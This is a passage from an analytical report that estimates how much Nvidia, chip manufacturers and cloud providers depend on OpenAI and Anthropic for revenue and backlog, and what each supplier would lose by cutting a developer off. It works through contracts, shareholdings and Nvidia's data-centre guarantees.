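Nvidia's revenue for the first three quarters of fiscal 2027, which ends in January 2027, was $293.6 billion, and it forecast $130 billion for the fourth. Kress expected revenue to grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028. That would take annual revenue from about $424 billion to about $720 billion, and a 25% share of it would be about $180 billion.

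### Estimating OpenAI's share

The August call also included figures for estimating Nvidia's potential revenue from OpenAI as an end user. Kress said OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" came to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems through 2030. Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt had risen from $18 billion with its older Hopper chips to $25 billion with Blackwell, and to $40 billion with Vera Rubin, the generation that began shipping in August 2026.

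The estimate needs three steps:

1. Work out how many gigawatts of Nvidia systems suppliers will install for the developer in one year.
2. Multiply by Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt.
3. Divide by Nvidia's total revenue for the same year.

For fiscal 2028, which runs roughly from February 2027 to January 2028, the first step requires a guess because Kress did not say how much of the 12 gigawatts already existed. If 2 gigawatts did, 10 remained to be installed in the 52 months from September 2026 to the end of 2030. An even pace would add 2.3 gigawatts a year. At $40 billion per gigawatt, that would bring Nvidia about $92 billion. Dividing by $720 billion gives an end-user share of 13%.

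The pace is unlikely to be even. About 4.25 gigawatts will go to a site in Ohio where Nvidia is guaranteeing part of OpenAI's rent, and Nvidia doesn't expect the first data centre there to open until fiscal 2029. If none of the Ohio chips ship before then, the other 5.75 gigawatts would be spread over the period, or 1.3 a year. Nvidia would get $53 billion, and OpenAI's share would be 7%.

Kress's forecast that the supported labs will account for a quarter of Nvidia's revenue implies a higher figure. She described support for 4.25 gigawatts for OpenAI and nearly 2 gigawatts for the other lab, so OpenAI has about 68% of the capacity she mentioned. If it also makes 68% of the supported labs' purchases in fiscal 2028, it will account for 17% of Nvidia's revenue, or about $122 billion. This split is crude because it relies on a site that will hardly have opened by then.

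| Estimate for fiscal 2028 | Gigawatts for OpenAI | Nvidia's revenue ($ billion) | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: Ohio chips ship later | 1.3 | 53 | 7% |
| Middle: even pace to 2030 | 2.3 | 92 | 13% |
| High: 68% of the supported labs' quarter | 3.1 | 122 | 17% |

The middle estimate is hard to reconcile with the forecast of a quarter. If OpenAI accounts for only $92 billion of the $180 billion, other supported labs must account for the remaining $88 billion. That is about 2.2 gigawatts in a single year, more than all the capacity Kress said Nvidia would support for the second lab. Either OpenAI will take chips faster than at an even pace, or Nvidia is counting other labs or purchases that she did not describe. This is some reason to prefer the upper half of the range.

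Other assumptions would lower the estimate. The $40 billion is the most Nvidia can expect from a gigawatt when the buyer takes its processors, networking equipment and other parts, and some buyers will take less. Some of the systems may also be older than Vera Rubin, which brought in $20 billion in the October quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), less than a fifth of data-centre revenue. If half of OpenAI's new capacity in fiscal 2028 were Blackwell, the middle estimate would fall from 13% to 10%.

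Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia raised its fiscal 2028 forecast in November, so the $720 billion total is probably too low. If revenue were $800 billion, the middle estimate of the share would be 11.5%. The share changes only modestly with the number of gigawatts already installed, from 14% if OpenAI had only 1 gigawatt in August 2026 to 10% if it had 4.

The most important assumption is that OpenAI carries out its plans. Kress said that the frontier labs were "growing faster than what their balance sheets and credit profiles can support". Cloud companies and landlords would buy most of the machines and recover the cost in rent, so OpenAI would not have to find $92 billion in the year. But someone has to lend the money first, and if a lender lost confidence in OpenAI, OpenAI's share of Nvidia's revenue could fall very quickly.

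By the same method, each gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems that another developer receives in fiscal 2028 is worth about 5.6% of Nvidia's revenue that year. If the second lab's 2 gigawatts all arrived that year, the lab would account for 11% of revenue, not counting any capacity it had secured without help. If they arrived over two years, its share would be under 6% a year. Anthropic's share is harder to estimate from gigawatts alone because it also runs its models on chips that Google and Amazon designed, which bring Nvidia little or no revenue.

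The same method works for cloud companies. Amazon plans to add 2 million Nvidia processors over the two years to July 2028. Kress said the Ohio site's 4.25 gigawatts would hold about 1.5 million, so Amazon's order is roughly 5.7 gigawatts. If it were all Vera Rubin, it would be worth up to $113 billion a year, or 16% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2028. That is more than the middle estimate for OpenAI, but the two percentages overlap because Amazon will rent some of these machines to frontier developers.

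### What is at stake for Nvidia

OpenAI's share of 7% to 17% is well below the 21% that Nvidia's largest direct customer reached in the April quarter. Kress expected a gross margin of 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028. At that margin, OpenAI's business would still bring Nvidia between $39 billion and $88 billion of gross profit that year, with a middle estimate of $67 billion. This is the term G in the decision rule, before allowing for what Nvidia could recover by selling the chips to someone else.

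A sudden break might also put payments for delivered chips at risk. Nvidia has begun giving some customers with good credit ratings more time to pay for large orders. In April 2026 its customers owed it $40.7 billion, equal to about 45 days of sales. By October they owed $81 billion, according to Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026). That was equal to about 64 days of sales.

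Assemblers and cloud companies presumably owe most of the debt, since they place the orders. They would owe Nvidia the money whether or not OpenAI could still use the machines. But a cloud company that had just lost its largest tenant at Nvidia's request would be in a strong position to ask for more time or a discount on its next order. Refusing could therefore cost Nvidia more than its profit on OpenAI's own chips.

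### TSMC and the memory makers

TSMC's largest customers design chips but don't manufacture them. They include Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, as well as Apple, whose chips go mostly into phones and computers. The memory makers sell high-bandwidth memory to mostly the same AI chip designers, and ordinary memory to cloud companies and makers of servers, phones and personal computers. For Nvidia's chips, two or three companies stand between TSMC and a developer such as OpenAI: Nvidia itself, usually an assembler, and a cloud company.

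Much less of this money reaches Nvidia's suppliers. If Nvidia's gross margin is about 72.5% in fiscal 2028, its cost of sales will be 27.5 cents per dollar of revenue. The $92 billion from OpenAI's systems would then correspond to about $25 billion of costs (range $15 billion to $34 billion). TSMC and the memory makers would get only part of this, since these costs also include other components, Nvidia's own manufacturing staff and write-offs of unsold stock.

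Multiplying a chip designer's share of a manufacturer's revenue by a developer's share of the designer's revenue gives an estimate of the developer's share of the manufacturer's revenue. If the developer uses chips from several designers, the estimate is the sum of the results for each designer.

The table applies this to OpenAI and Nvidia. The columns use the estimates above, and the rows use hypothetical values for Nvidia's share of a manufacturer's revenue.

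| Nvidia's share of the manufacturer's revenue | OpenAI at 7% of Nvidia | OpenAI at 13% of Nvidia | OpenAI at 17% of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| 40% | 2.8% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Even if a manufacturer got 40% of its revenue from Nvidia, less than 7% of its total revenue would come from OpenAI through Nvidia. This estimate assumes that OpenAI's systems use the same mix of parts as Nvidia's other products. That isn't quite true, since gaming cards don't use high-bandwidth memory, but the error should be small because data centres brought in 93% of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter.

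A manufacturer depends much more on Nvidia itself, and that would probably matter more to its decision. Suppose a government asks TSMC to help keep new chips from OpenAI. If Nvidia agrees to the plan, TSMC risks a few per cent of its revenue at most, and can use the factory time for other chips. If Nvidia objects, TSMC has to consider all its business with Nvidia. Its managers would have good reason to consult Nvidia before answering the government.

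The memory makers have some protection against the loss of a developer because Nvidia has promised to buy from them years ahead. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in April to $390 billion in October. Insider attributes the increase since July mainly to long-term contracts for memory. At the rate of spending implied by Nvidia's August forecast, $390 billion is about two years of costs.

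If OpenAI stopped taking chips, Nvidia would still have to honour these contracts unless their terms let it cancel or delay. It would keep paying the memory makers and would have to find other users for the memory or bear the loss. In terms of the decision rule, long contracts move stranded commitments from the memory makers to Nvidia, so cutting off one developer would cost a memory maker less and Nvidia more.

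The memory makers also get a growing share of what developers spend. Kress said in August that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further. Largely for this reason, she lowered Nvidia's expected gross margin for fiscal 2028 from about 75% to 72% or 73%. Nvidia's costs would therefore rise from about 25 cents to about 27.5 cents per dollar of revenue, and much of the increase would go to SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

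### Custom chips

The supply chain is shorter when a developer orders its own chip. Broadcom helps a small number of very large buyers design AI chips, then has TSMC manufacture them. Google has worked with Broadcom this way for years, and OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would too. The developer can then be Broadcom's direct customer, with no other company between it and TSMC.

A smaller chip designer can contribute about as much as Nvidia to an AI developer's indirect share of TSMC's revenue if it relies more heavily on that developer. Suppose Nvidia accounts for 20% of a manufacturer's revenue and OpenAI for 13% of Nvidia's. OpenAI then indirectly accounts for 2.6% of the manufacturer's revenue. If a custom-chip designer accounts for only 8% of the manufacturer's revenue but gets 30% of its own revenue from OpenAI, that adds 2.4 percentage points, bringing OpenAI's total share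 to 5%.

If Broadcom got 30% of its revenue from one developer, it would depend on that developer much more than Nvidia depends on any one developer in the estimates, and its product would be harder to sell to anyone else. Nvidia's processors run models from every major developer, but a chip that Broadcom designs for OpenAI's models and data centres may have no other buyer once TSMC has made it. TSMC could still use unfilled factory time to make something else. With the same revenue at stake, Broadcom would probably lose more than Nvidia by refusing OpenAI, and TSMC would probably lose less than either.

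## Company accounts: the cloud providers

Cloud providers usually bill frontier AI developers directly, so their dependence on those developers takes fewer steps to measure than Nvidia's. Microsoft publishes what OpenAI pays it. For Oracle, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, most of the evidence comes from contracts that OpenAI has announced or that Anthropic described in its autumn 2026 filing to go public.

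### Microsoft

OpenAI brought Microsoft $24.1 billion of revenue in the fiscal year to June 2026, according to Prior (2026) in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, an article on Microsoft's annual report. That includes rent for computing power and a share of OpenAI's sales. In the quarter to September, OpenAI brought in $10 billion. This was about 11% of Microsoft's revenue and more than it made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices, as Bishop (2026) pointed out in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*.

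The annual figure fits what Microsoft (2026) told investors on its July earnings call. Its cloud revenue for the year was $214 billion, and "nearly 90%" came from customers outside "frontier model companies", so those companies supplied a little over 10%, or somewhat more than $21 billion. OpenAI's $24.1 billion would be 11.3% of that revenue if all of it counted as cloud revenue.

OpenAI's costs provide a second check. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts Microsoft's share of $34 billion in OpenAI costs at close to half, or nearly $17 billion. Those costs are probably for calendar 2025, half a year earlier than Microsoft's fiscal year. Because OpenAI is growing so fast, the $17 billion is compatible with the $24.1 billion.

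Microsoft's apparent dependence on OpenAI varies greatly with the revenue total used for comparison. OpenAI accounted for 7% of Microsoft's total revenue in fiscal 2026. Azure, the division that rents out computing power, had revenue of just over $100 billion, so OpenAI could have accounted for up to 24% of that. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an outside estimate of OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue alone. For the decision to withhold, the company's total revenue matters most because profits from Office can cover a loss at Azure, though the head of Azure may see it differently.

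Microsoft does not publish its profit margin on OpenAI's business. If it earned the 65% gross margin that its overall cloud business reported for the June quarter, $40 billion a year from OpenAI would produce $26 billion of gross profit. The real margin could be lower, since Microsoft says AI infrastructure has reduced its cloud margin. Revenue-sharing payments push the margin up because they cost Microsoft almost nothing to earn.

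OpenAI's share of Microsoft's backlog is much larger than its share of revenue. The commercial backlog was $678 billion in June 2026, up 84% in a year, or 25% excluding OpenAI. A common estimate is that OpenAI accounts for nearly a third of the backlog, which is consistent with Microsoft's figures. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1* lists a backlog of $368 billion for June 2025. If none of that was OpenAI's, the rest of the backlog grew by 25% to $460 billion, leaving $218 billion, or 32% of the total, for OpenAI.

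This estimate is a minimum, because every dollar OpenAI already owed in June 2025 adds $1.25 to it. If OpenAI accounted for $40 billion of the backlog at that time, the other customers' part grew from $328 billion to $410 billion, which leaves $268 billion for OpenAI, or 40% of the total.

The higher figure is probably more accurate. In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that analyses the company, noted that Microsoft's results for the previous quarter did not include it. According to news reports on Microsoft's January 2026 results, OpenAI accounted for about 45% of a $625 billion backlog, or $281 billion. If OpenAI used perhaps $14 billion of that over the next six months, $267 billion would remain, or 39% of the June total.

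Much of the 25% growth excluding OpenAI came from another frontier developer, Anthropic, which signed a contract with Microsoft in November 2025 and has now committed to spend at least $44.9 billion. If all of that was in the June backlog, the backlog from customers other than OpenAI and Anthropic grew by only 11% to 13% in a year. But Microsoft said that all the growth between March and June came from customers outside the frontier model companies. The total backlog then stopped growing and stood at $677 billion in September, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results.

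### Why shares of backlog and revenue differ

Suppose a cloud provider has $100 billion in annual revenue. Ordinary customers pay $90 billion of it and have an average of one year left on their contracts, so they add about $90 billion to the backlog. An AI developer pays the other $10 billion and has promised $110 billion over the next five years, mostly for data centres still under construction. The developer accounts for 10% of the provider's revenue and 55% of its $200 billion backlog.

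Long contracts, planned growth and customers who pay month by month all contribute to the gap. Monthly customers do so because they add to revenue but hardly at all to backlog. At its September rate of spending, OpenAI would need about six and a half years to work through its part of Microsoft's backlog. Microsoft's other customers would need about two years to work through theirs if their spending continued at the current rate of cloud revenue.

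The gap can also reverse late in a contract, so a supplier's backlog can look well diversified when its income depends most on one developer. Halfway through the last year of its contract, the developer in the example might be paying $30 billion a year with only $15 billion left to pay. If nothing else had changed, it would then account for 25% of revenue but 14% of backlog.

Backlog also does not measure what a provider would lose by refusing a customer, because the provider would lose the profit on future capacity but can avoid building some of it. Microsoft expected to earn only about 30% of its June backlog within twelve months, and it had not yet built some of the capacity needed for the rest.

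Companies also define backlog differently:

- Microsoft's commercial figure includes business software subscriptions and part of LinkedIn, which makes OpenAI's share smaller than it would be for Azure alone.
- Amazon's figure covers contracts that originally ran for more than a year, mainly for cloud services.
- Google leaves out contracts of a year or less and those that customers can cancel.
- Oracle's figure covers the whole company, including software.
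- CoreWeave publishes a wider "revenue backlog", which adds other amounts it expects to earn under signed contracts.

Backlog usually includes a contract's minimum payment but not spending above it, so a contract announced as worth "up to" some amount may add less than that to backlog.

### Oracle

Oracle's backlog rose from $138 billion in May 2025 to $455 billion in August. In September OpenAI valued its data-centre partnership with Oracle at more than $300 billion over five years. The timing and size suggest that this contract accounts for most of the increase, although Oracle also signed large contracts with other customers that quarter.

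Oracle's backlog was $553 billion by February 2026. If OpenAI accounted for $300 billion of this, its share was about 54%. This estimate comes from OpenAI's announcement and is less reliable than Microsoft's disclosed revenue figure. The partnership's value may include spending that Oracle cannot yet count in its backlog, and Oracle had already earned a little of the money.

Oracle's revenue was $17.2 billion in the quarter to February 2026, or $69 billion a year at that rate. Spread evenly over five years, the OpenAI contract would pay Oracle $60 billion a year. Once all the capacity was running, OpenAI would account for about 47% of Oracle's revenue if the rest of the business stayed the same size. Growth in the rest of the business would lower that share, but OpenAI's share of Oracle's revenue would still be several times its current share of Microsoft's.

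Oracle's accounts will therefore show a sharp rise in dependence some years after it signed the contract. If Oracle agreed to a request to withhold service in the early years, it would lose relatively little current revenue. But it would already have borrowed to build the data centres by then, so it would be a mistake to wait for a high revenue share before worrying about Oracle's independence.

### Amazon

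Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a backlog of roughly $578 billion at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic has promised AWS at least $110 billion over the ten years to April 2036, which Sean calculates is about 19% of that backlog.

OpenAI may account for more. In November 2025 it agreed to buy $38 billion of AWS services over seven years, and the following February it added $100 billion over eight years. The $138 billion total is 24% of the backlog, which brings the two developers' combined share to 43%. This is probably slightly too high, because AWS had already recognized some of the money as revenue by September.

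AWS's backlog was about $200 billion a year earlier. The two developers' commitments could account for up to two-thirds of the increase since then. Some of Anthropic's new minimum commitment may replace an older one, which would lower that share.

The revenue shares are smaller. AWS had revenue of $37.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $150 billion. Anthropic's minimum spending averages $11 billion a year, or 7% of that revenue, and OpenAI's announced spending averages about $18 billion, or 12%. These percentages are only a rough guide to the contracts' size relative to AWS's current business, because neither company will pay in equal instalments and AWS is growing.

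Amazon's total revenue was about $717 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's average minimum is only 1.5% of that. But much of that revenue comes from low-margin retail sales, so shares of total revenue understate the developers' importance to Amazon's profits.

### Google

Google Cloud's backlog almost doubled in three months, from about $240 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $460 billion in March 2026, the month Anthropic signed a contract with Google. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first public filing put the contract's minimum at about $114.5 billion through July 2033. The amended filing a week later raised this to $121.3 billion.

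The later figure is 26% of Google Cloud's March backlog, although amendments since March may account for part of that figure. Anthropic's minimum spending averages $16.5 billion a year, which would be 21% of Google Cloud's annual revenue at its early 2026 rate of $20 billion a quarter. Google Cloud's revenue therefore seems to depend more on Anthropic than AWS's does. The same spending is about 4% of revenue for Google's parent company, Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising.

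Anthropic also expects to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on computing with Google's own chips (TPUs), for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Google is only one of the suppliers of that capacity, and Anthropic left the amount out of its table of commitments because it depends on delivery, price and other conditions. If all of the spending went to Google and counted as backlog, Anthropic's share of Google's backlog could exceed half.

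An earlier press report put Anthropic's commitment to Google at $200 billion over five years, which would have been about 43% of the March backlog. Zinner cautions that the report and the filing may cover different agreements. The gap between their figures is still a reason to be careful with announced figures for other contracts, especially those without a published minimum.

OpenAI also rents from Google Cloud, but neither company has published an amount. Google DeepMind would not appear as an outside customer.

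### CoreWeave

CoreWeave is much smaller than the other four, with revenue of $5.1 billion in 2025 and a backlog of $66.8 billion at the end of that year. OpenAI had signed contracts with it worth up to $22.4 billion, equal to 34% of the backlog.

OpenAI's real share of CoreWeave's backlog was probably somewhat lower. In September 2025, when the backlog was $55.6 billion, CoreWeave said that no customer accounted for more than about 35% of it. OpenAI's part was therefore at most about $19.5 billion, even though it had already announced all of its contracts, worth up to $22.4 billion. The gap could exist because CoreWeave had already earned some of the revenue and because "up to" $22.4 billion is not a firm commitment.

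Microsoft was CoreWeave's largest customer in 2024, accounting for 62% of revenue. Microsoft may have used some of the capacity it rented for OpenAI, in which case CoreWeave depended on OpenAI more than its customer list showed. If asked to cut off OpenAI, CoreWeave would then have to find out from Microsoft which machines OpenAI was using, or cut off Microsoft as well.

### What the developers have promised

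Anthropic's amended filing lists $895.4 billion of future spending on computing and infrastructure. Microsoft, Google and Amazon account for $276.2 billion, or 31%. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company and a competitor of Anthropic, accounts for up to $120.5 billion. If the total includes the full $120.5 billion, nearly $500 billion remains for other suppliers, including Broadcom, which leases equipment to Anthropic.

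Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments, $213.8 billion is subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*, and some payments extend to 2045. That leaves $681.6 billion with neither. Dividing even this amount by one supplier's backlog would be wrong, because it covers many suppliers and may include costs, such as equipment leases, that no cloud provider counts as backlog.

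OpenAI's announcements allow a rougher division. The table gives both developers' published commitments in billions of dollars. A dash means that no amount is public or no contract is known.

| Supplier | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | At least 44.9, November 2026 to June 2033 | 250 of additional services, announced October 2025 |
| Oracle | – | More than 300 over five years, announced September 2025 |
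| Amazon | At least 110.0, May 2026 to April 2036 | 138 over seven to eight years, announced November 2025 and February 2026 |
| Google | At least 121.3, April 2026 to July 2033 | – |
| SpaceXAI | Up to 120.5, into 2029, cancellable | – |
| CoreWeave | – | Up to 22.4, announced March to September 2025 |

OpenAI's four amounts add up to about $710 billion, but in February 2026 the company reportedly told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. Both figures can be right if enough of the spending falls after 2030. If not, at least one supplier will receive less than the headline amount or receive it later.

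Anthropic's actual spending is another check. It spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so all its suppliers together could have earned at most about that much from it. Microsoft alone earned slightly more from OpenAI that quarter. Anthropic's bills are about to rise steeply because $69.8 billion of its commitments are due in the twelve months from October.

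SpaceXAI could soon be Anthropic's largest supplier by yearly spending. At the expected full rate of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay it about $37 billion a year, compared with minimums averaging $34 billion a year for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. Either side can end the SpaceXAI agreements on 90 days' notice after the first months of 2027, so little of the $120.5 billion would count as firm backlog, even though SpaceXAI might depend heavily on the income.

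Each developer has so many suppliers that one provider's refusal would be unlikely to stop it. Amazon's average minimum, for example, is about 16% of what Anthropic owes over the next year.

The developers might also fail to pay. At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments and $14.8 billion of unused credit, about twice what falls due in a year. Later payments depend on continued sales, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) stresses that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. A provider should discount its backlog for this risk when estimating what refusal would cost.

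### Which providers could survive a refusal

Microsoft could lose OpenAI and remain very profitable. Its operating income was $45.9 billion in the quarter to September. Losing the $10 billion from OpenAI without saving any costs would reduce that by 22%, to $35.9 billion. Microsoft might also have trouble collecting the $7.2 billion that OpenAI owed it at the end of September (dasTECHNO, *Microsoft Quartalszahlen*, 2026), but that is less than one month's operating cash flow at the pace of the June quarter, when the total was $55.4 billion.

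Amazon and Google also have large businesses outside the cloud. Amazon could still face a considerable loss if it cut off a developer. According to Sean, it has signed $165 billion of leases that have not yet started, and it would have to find other uses for any it had intended for that developer or keep paying for empty space.

Oracle is less able to absorb the loss of a large customer. It had more than $100 billion of debt by late 2025, and its spending on data centres already exceeded the cash its business brought in. Suppose OpenAI pays Oracle $60 billion a year, and $42 billion of the yearly costs of serving it would continue if it left. Suppose also that the rest of Oracle earns $18 billion a year before interest, about what the company earned in fiscal 2025. Without OpenAI, Oracle would lose $24 billion a year before interest. It would have to replace 40% of OpenAI's payments with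 revenue from other customers to break even, and more to pay interest on its debt.

CoreWeave had even less protection against losing a large customer. In the quarter to September 2025, it had operating income of about $52 million and interest expense of $311 million. It was relying on new capacity and future rent to service its debts. Losing a customer with a third of the backlog could leave it unable to borrow on acceptable terms, even if that customer accounted for much less of its current revenue.

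Oracle or CoreWeave might therefore resist a request that Microsoft could afford to grant. Their lenders could resist too, since they would bear part of the loss if the company defaulted. To get help from either company, a government might have to offer compensation or find a replacement tenant, whereas with Microsoft it could concentrate on persuading managers that the danger was real.

But a company that can afford to refuse a developer may still be unwilling to. A 22% fall in operating income would be serious for Microsoft's managers and shareholders, and they could lose OpenAI's future spending as well as the present $10 billion a quarter. A smaller provider might also refuse sooner if the developer was already late with its payments.

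The table below gives the latest figures used here for each provider. For contracts, the share of revenue is the average yearly payment divided by the provider's annualised revenue. The Oracle calculation also adds OpenAI's payments to the revenue total. Only the figures for OpenAI's share of Microsoft's revenue come from the provider's own disclosures of what the developer paid.

| Provider and developer | Provider's revenue | Developer's share of revenue | Provider's backlog | Developer's share of backlog | Basis for the shares |
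|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, OpenAI | $331bn, year to June 2026 | 7% | $678bn, June 2026 | 32% to 40% | Revenue disclosed; backlog estimated from growth rates |
| Microsoft, OpenAI | $92.3bn, quarter to September 2026 | 11% | $677bn, September 2026 | No separate estimate | Revenue disclosed |
| Microsoft, Anthropic | $92.3bn, quarter to September 2026 | 2% once running | $677bn, September 2026 | 7% | Estimated from Anthropic's minimum |
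| Oracle, OpenAI | $17.2bn, quarter to February 2026 | 47% once running | $553bn, February 2026 | 54% | Estimated from OpenAI's announcement |
| AWS, Anthropic | $37.6bn, quarter to March 2026 | 7% | $578bn, September 2026 | 19% | Estimated from Anthropic's minimum |
| AWS, OpenAI | $37.6bn, quarter to March 2026 | 12% | $578bn, September 2026 | 24% | Estimated from OpenAI's announcements |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic | $20.0bn, quarter to March 2026 | 21% | More than $460bn, March 2026 | 26% | Estimated from Anthropic's minimum |
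| CoreWeave, OpenAI | $5.1bn, year to December 2025 | Unknown | $66.8bn, December 2025 | Up to 34% | Estimated from announced contracts |

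## Contracts and investments that tie suppliers to developers

Cutting off a developer can cost a supplier more than the lost sales. The supplier may own shares in the developer or have promised to pay the developer's rent if it defaults. It may also have ordered parts or borrowed money on the assumption that the developer would keep buying. These appear in the decision rule as losses on shares, guarantees called and stranded commitments. Finding another customer for the machines reduces some of these losses, but not the loss on the shares.

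### Shares in the developer

Suppose a developer is worth $800 billion, and losing one cloud provider would reduce its value by a tenth. If that provider owned 20% of the developer, it would lose $16 billion on its shares, in addition to the rent that a provider with no stake would also lose.

Microsoft has the largest known stake. In October 2025 it announced that it owned about 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit company, a holding then worth about $135 billion. OpenAI has sold more shares since, so Microsoft's percentage is presumably lower now, though the holding may be worth more. If a cut-off reduced the October 2025 value by a fifth, Microsoft would lose $27 billion, about as much as the $26 billion of gross profit it might earn from OpenAI in a year. A suspension that investors expected to be short would reduce the value by less.

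The table lists the main investments that companies announced or the press reported up to April 2026.

| Supplier | Developer | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27% in October 2025 |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion, announced November 2025 |
| Amazon | Anthropic | $8 billion by late 2024; $5 billion more in April 2026, and up to $20 billion later |
| Amazon | OpenAI | Up to $50 billion, announced February 2026, of which $35 billion depends on conditions |
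| Google | Anthropic | About 14% in early 2025; $10 billion more in April 2026, and up to $30 billion later |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30 billion, announced February 2026 |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | Up to $10 billion, announced November 2025 |

Several of these suppliers have promised payments that depend on the developer meeting certain targets. A supplier would not lose money it had not yet paid, and it could withhold an instalment as a milder step than switching off machines.

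Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If one of them cut off OpenAI and OpenAI's users moved to Anthropic, it would recover part of its loss through its Anthropic stake. Google has a similar hedge against losses at Anthropic because it owns Google DeepMind, which competes for the same users. A stake might also help a supplier intervene early, since a large shareholder can privately press a developer to stop a project. Google would have less of this influence over Anthropic than the size of its stake suggests, because its early investments reportedly came without voting rights.

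Nvidia told investors on its August 2026 call that it had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier AI labs. According to Alpha Spread's summary of an earlier call, Nvidia invested in OpenAI and Anthropic to build closer technical relationships, widen the use of its CUDA software and earn a good financial return. Losing its whole $30 billion investment in OpenAI would cost Nvidia about six weeks of profit at the rate of the October quarter, when its net income was $64.9 billion.

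In the half-year to July 2026, Nvidia recorded $23.7 billion of gains on all its shareholdings, including those in listed companies. These gains made up 17% of its profit before tax. At the end of July, it had committed to invest another $25 billion in AI model makers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies, subject to some conditions.

OpenAI could also become a large shareholder in one of its suppliers, AMD, which is Nvidia's main rival in AI processors. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's processors, and AMD gave it warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, roughly a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI can buy the shares in stages as it takes delivery and as AMD's share price reaches set levels, the last of which is $600. At that price, the 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each gigawatt.

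The warrants are in effect a rebate that AMD pays in shares. If AMD stopped supplying OpenAI, it would lose the sales but would not have to issue the remaining shares, so stopping would cost it less than its revenue from OpenAI suggests. But OpenAI could become one of AMD's largest shareholders, with a vote on who runs the company.

### Nvidia's guarantees

Nvidia's largest guarantee is for a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, where the developer SB Energy will lease buildings to an affiliate of OpenAI. In July 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) described initial plans for a $250 billion guarantee and $350 billion of financing for chips. By August the guarantee had fallen to less than $120 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026), and Nvidia signed for a maximum of $105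 billion. Nvidia also invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy, according to *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026).

News reports differed on what Nvidia had guaranteed. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, reported that the guarantee covered the value of the data centres and not OpenAI's rent. Nvidia's filing for the July quarter contradicts this. In it, Nvidia promises to cover "defined portions of lease and power payments" if the tenant defaults in certain ways. It does not promise to cover the full cost of the site or everything the tenant owes.

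According to the filing, SB Energy will build the campus in nine phases, the first of which Nvidia expects in fiscal 2029. Nvidia's guarantee for each phase generally takes effect when that phase's lease begins and should shrink over the lease's 20 years. If the phases are equal, each would initially add about $11.7 billion in guarantees. The guarantees end early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating. In return for the guarantees, the site will host only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. Nvidia can also choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts there.

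This timing greatly affects what Nvidia would lose by refusing to supply OpenAI. If Nvidia stopped supplying it in 2027, no Ohio lease would have begun and Nvidia would owe nothing under the guarantees. By the early 2030s, several phases could be open. If Nvidia cut off supply then, OpenAI would presumably still owe rent on buildings it had trouble filling, because the site's terms exclude most other AI equipment. If OpenAI defaulted, Nvidia would have to pay rent on the site.

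Nvidia has a good commercial reason to take this risk. At $40 billion of potential revenue per gigawatt, filling 4.25 gigawatts with its chips once would bring in up to $170 billion in revenue. At the margin Nvidia expects for fiscal 2028, that would yield about $123 billion in gross profit, more than the maximum payment under the guarantees. Kress also expects the site to use several generations of chips over 20 years.

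Nvidia's guarantees totalled $108.5 billion in the July filing, of which $105 billion was for Ohio and $3.5 billion was for the leases of other AI cloud companies. By October the total was $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026), which cites the finance commentary Nvidia filed with the securities regulator. Up to $105 billion was still for Ohio, so the rest had grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in three months. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia had paid nothing under any of the guarantees by 25 October.

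Kress became interim chief executive in November after Jensen Huang resigned. She then explained that the Ohio guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). If a project stalls before then, Nvidia owes nothing. Kress called this a clarification of existing terms, but also said Nvidia was looking harder at which companies to help. Technopolis News adds that she had reportedly insisted on the cut from $250 billion to $105 billion.

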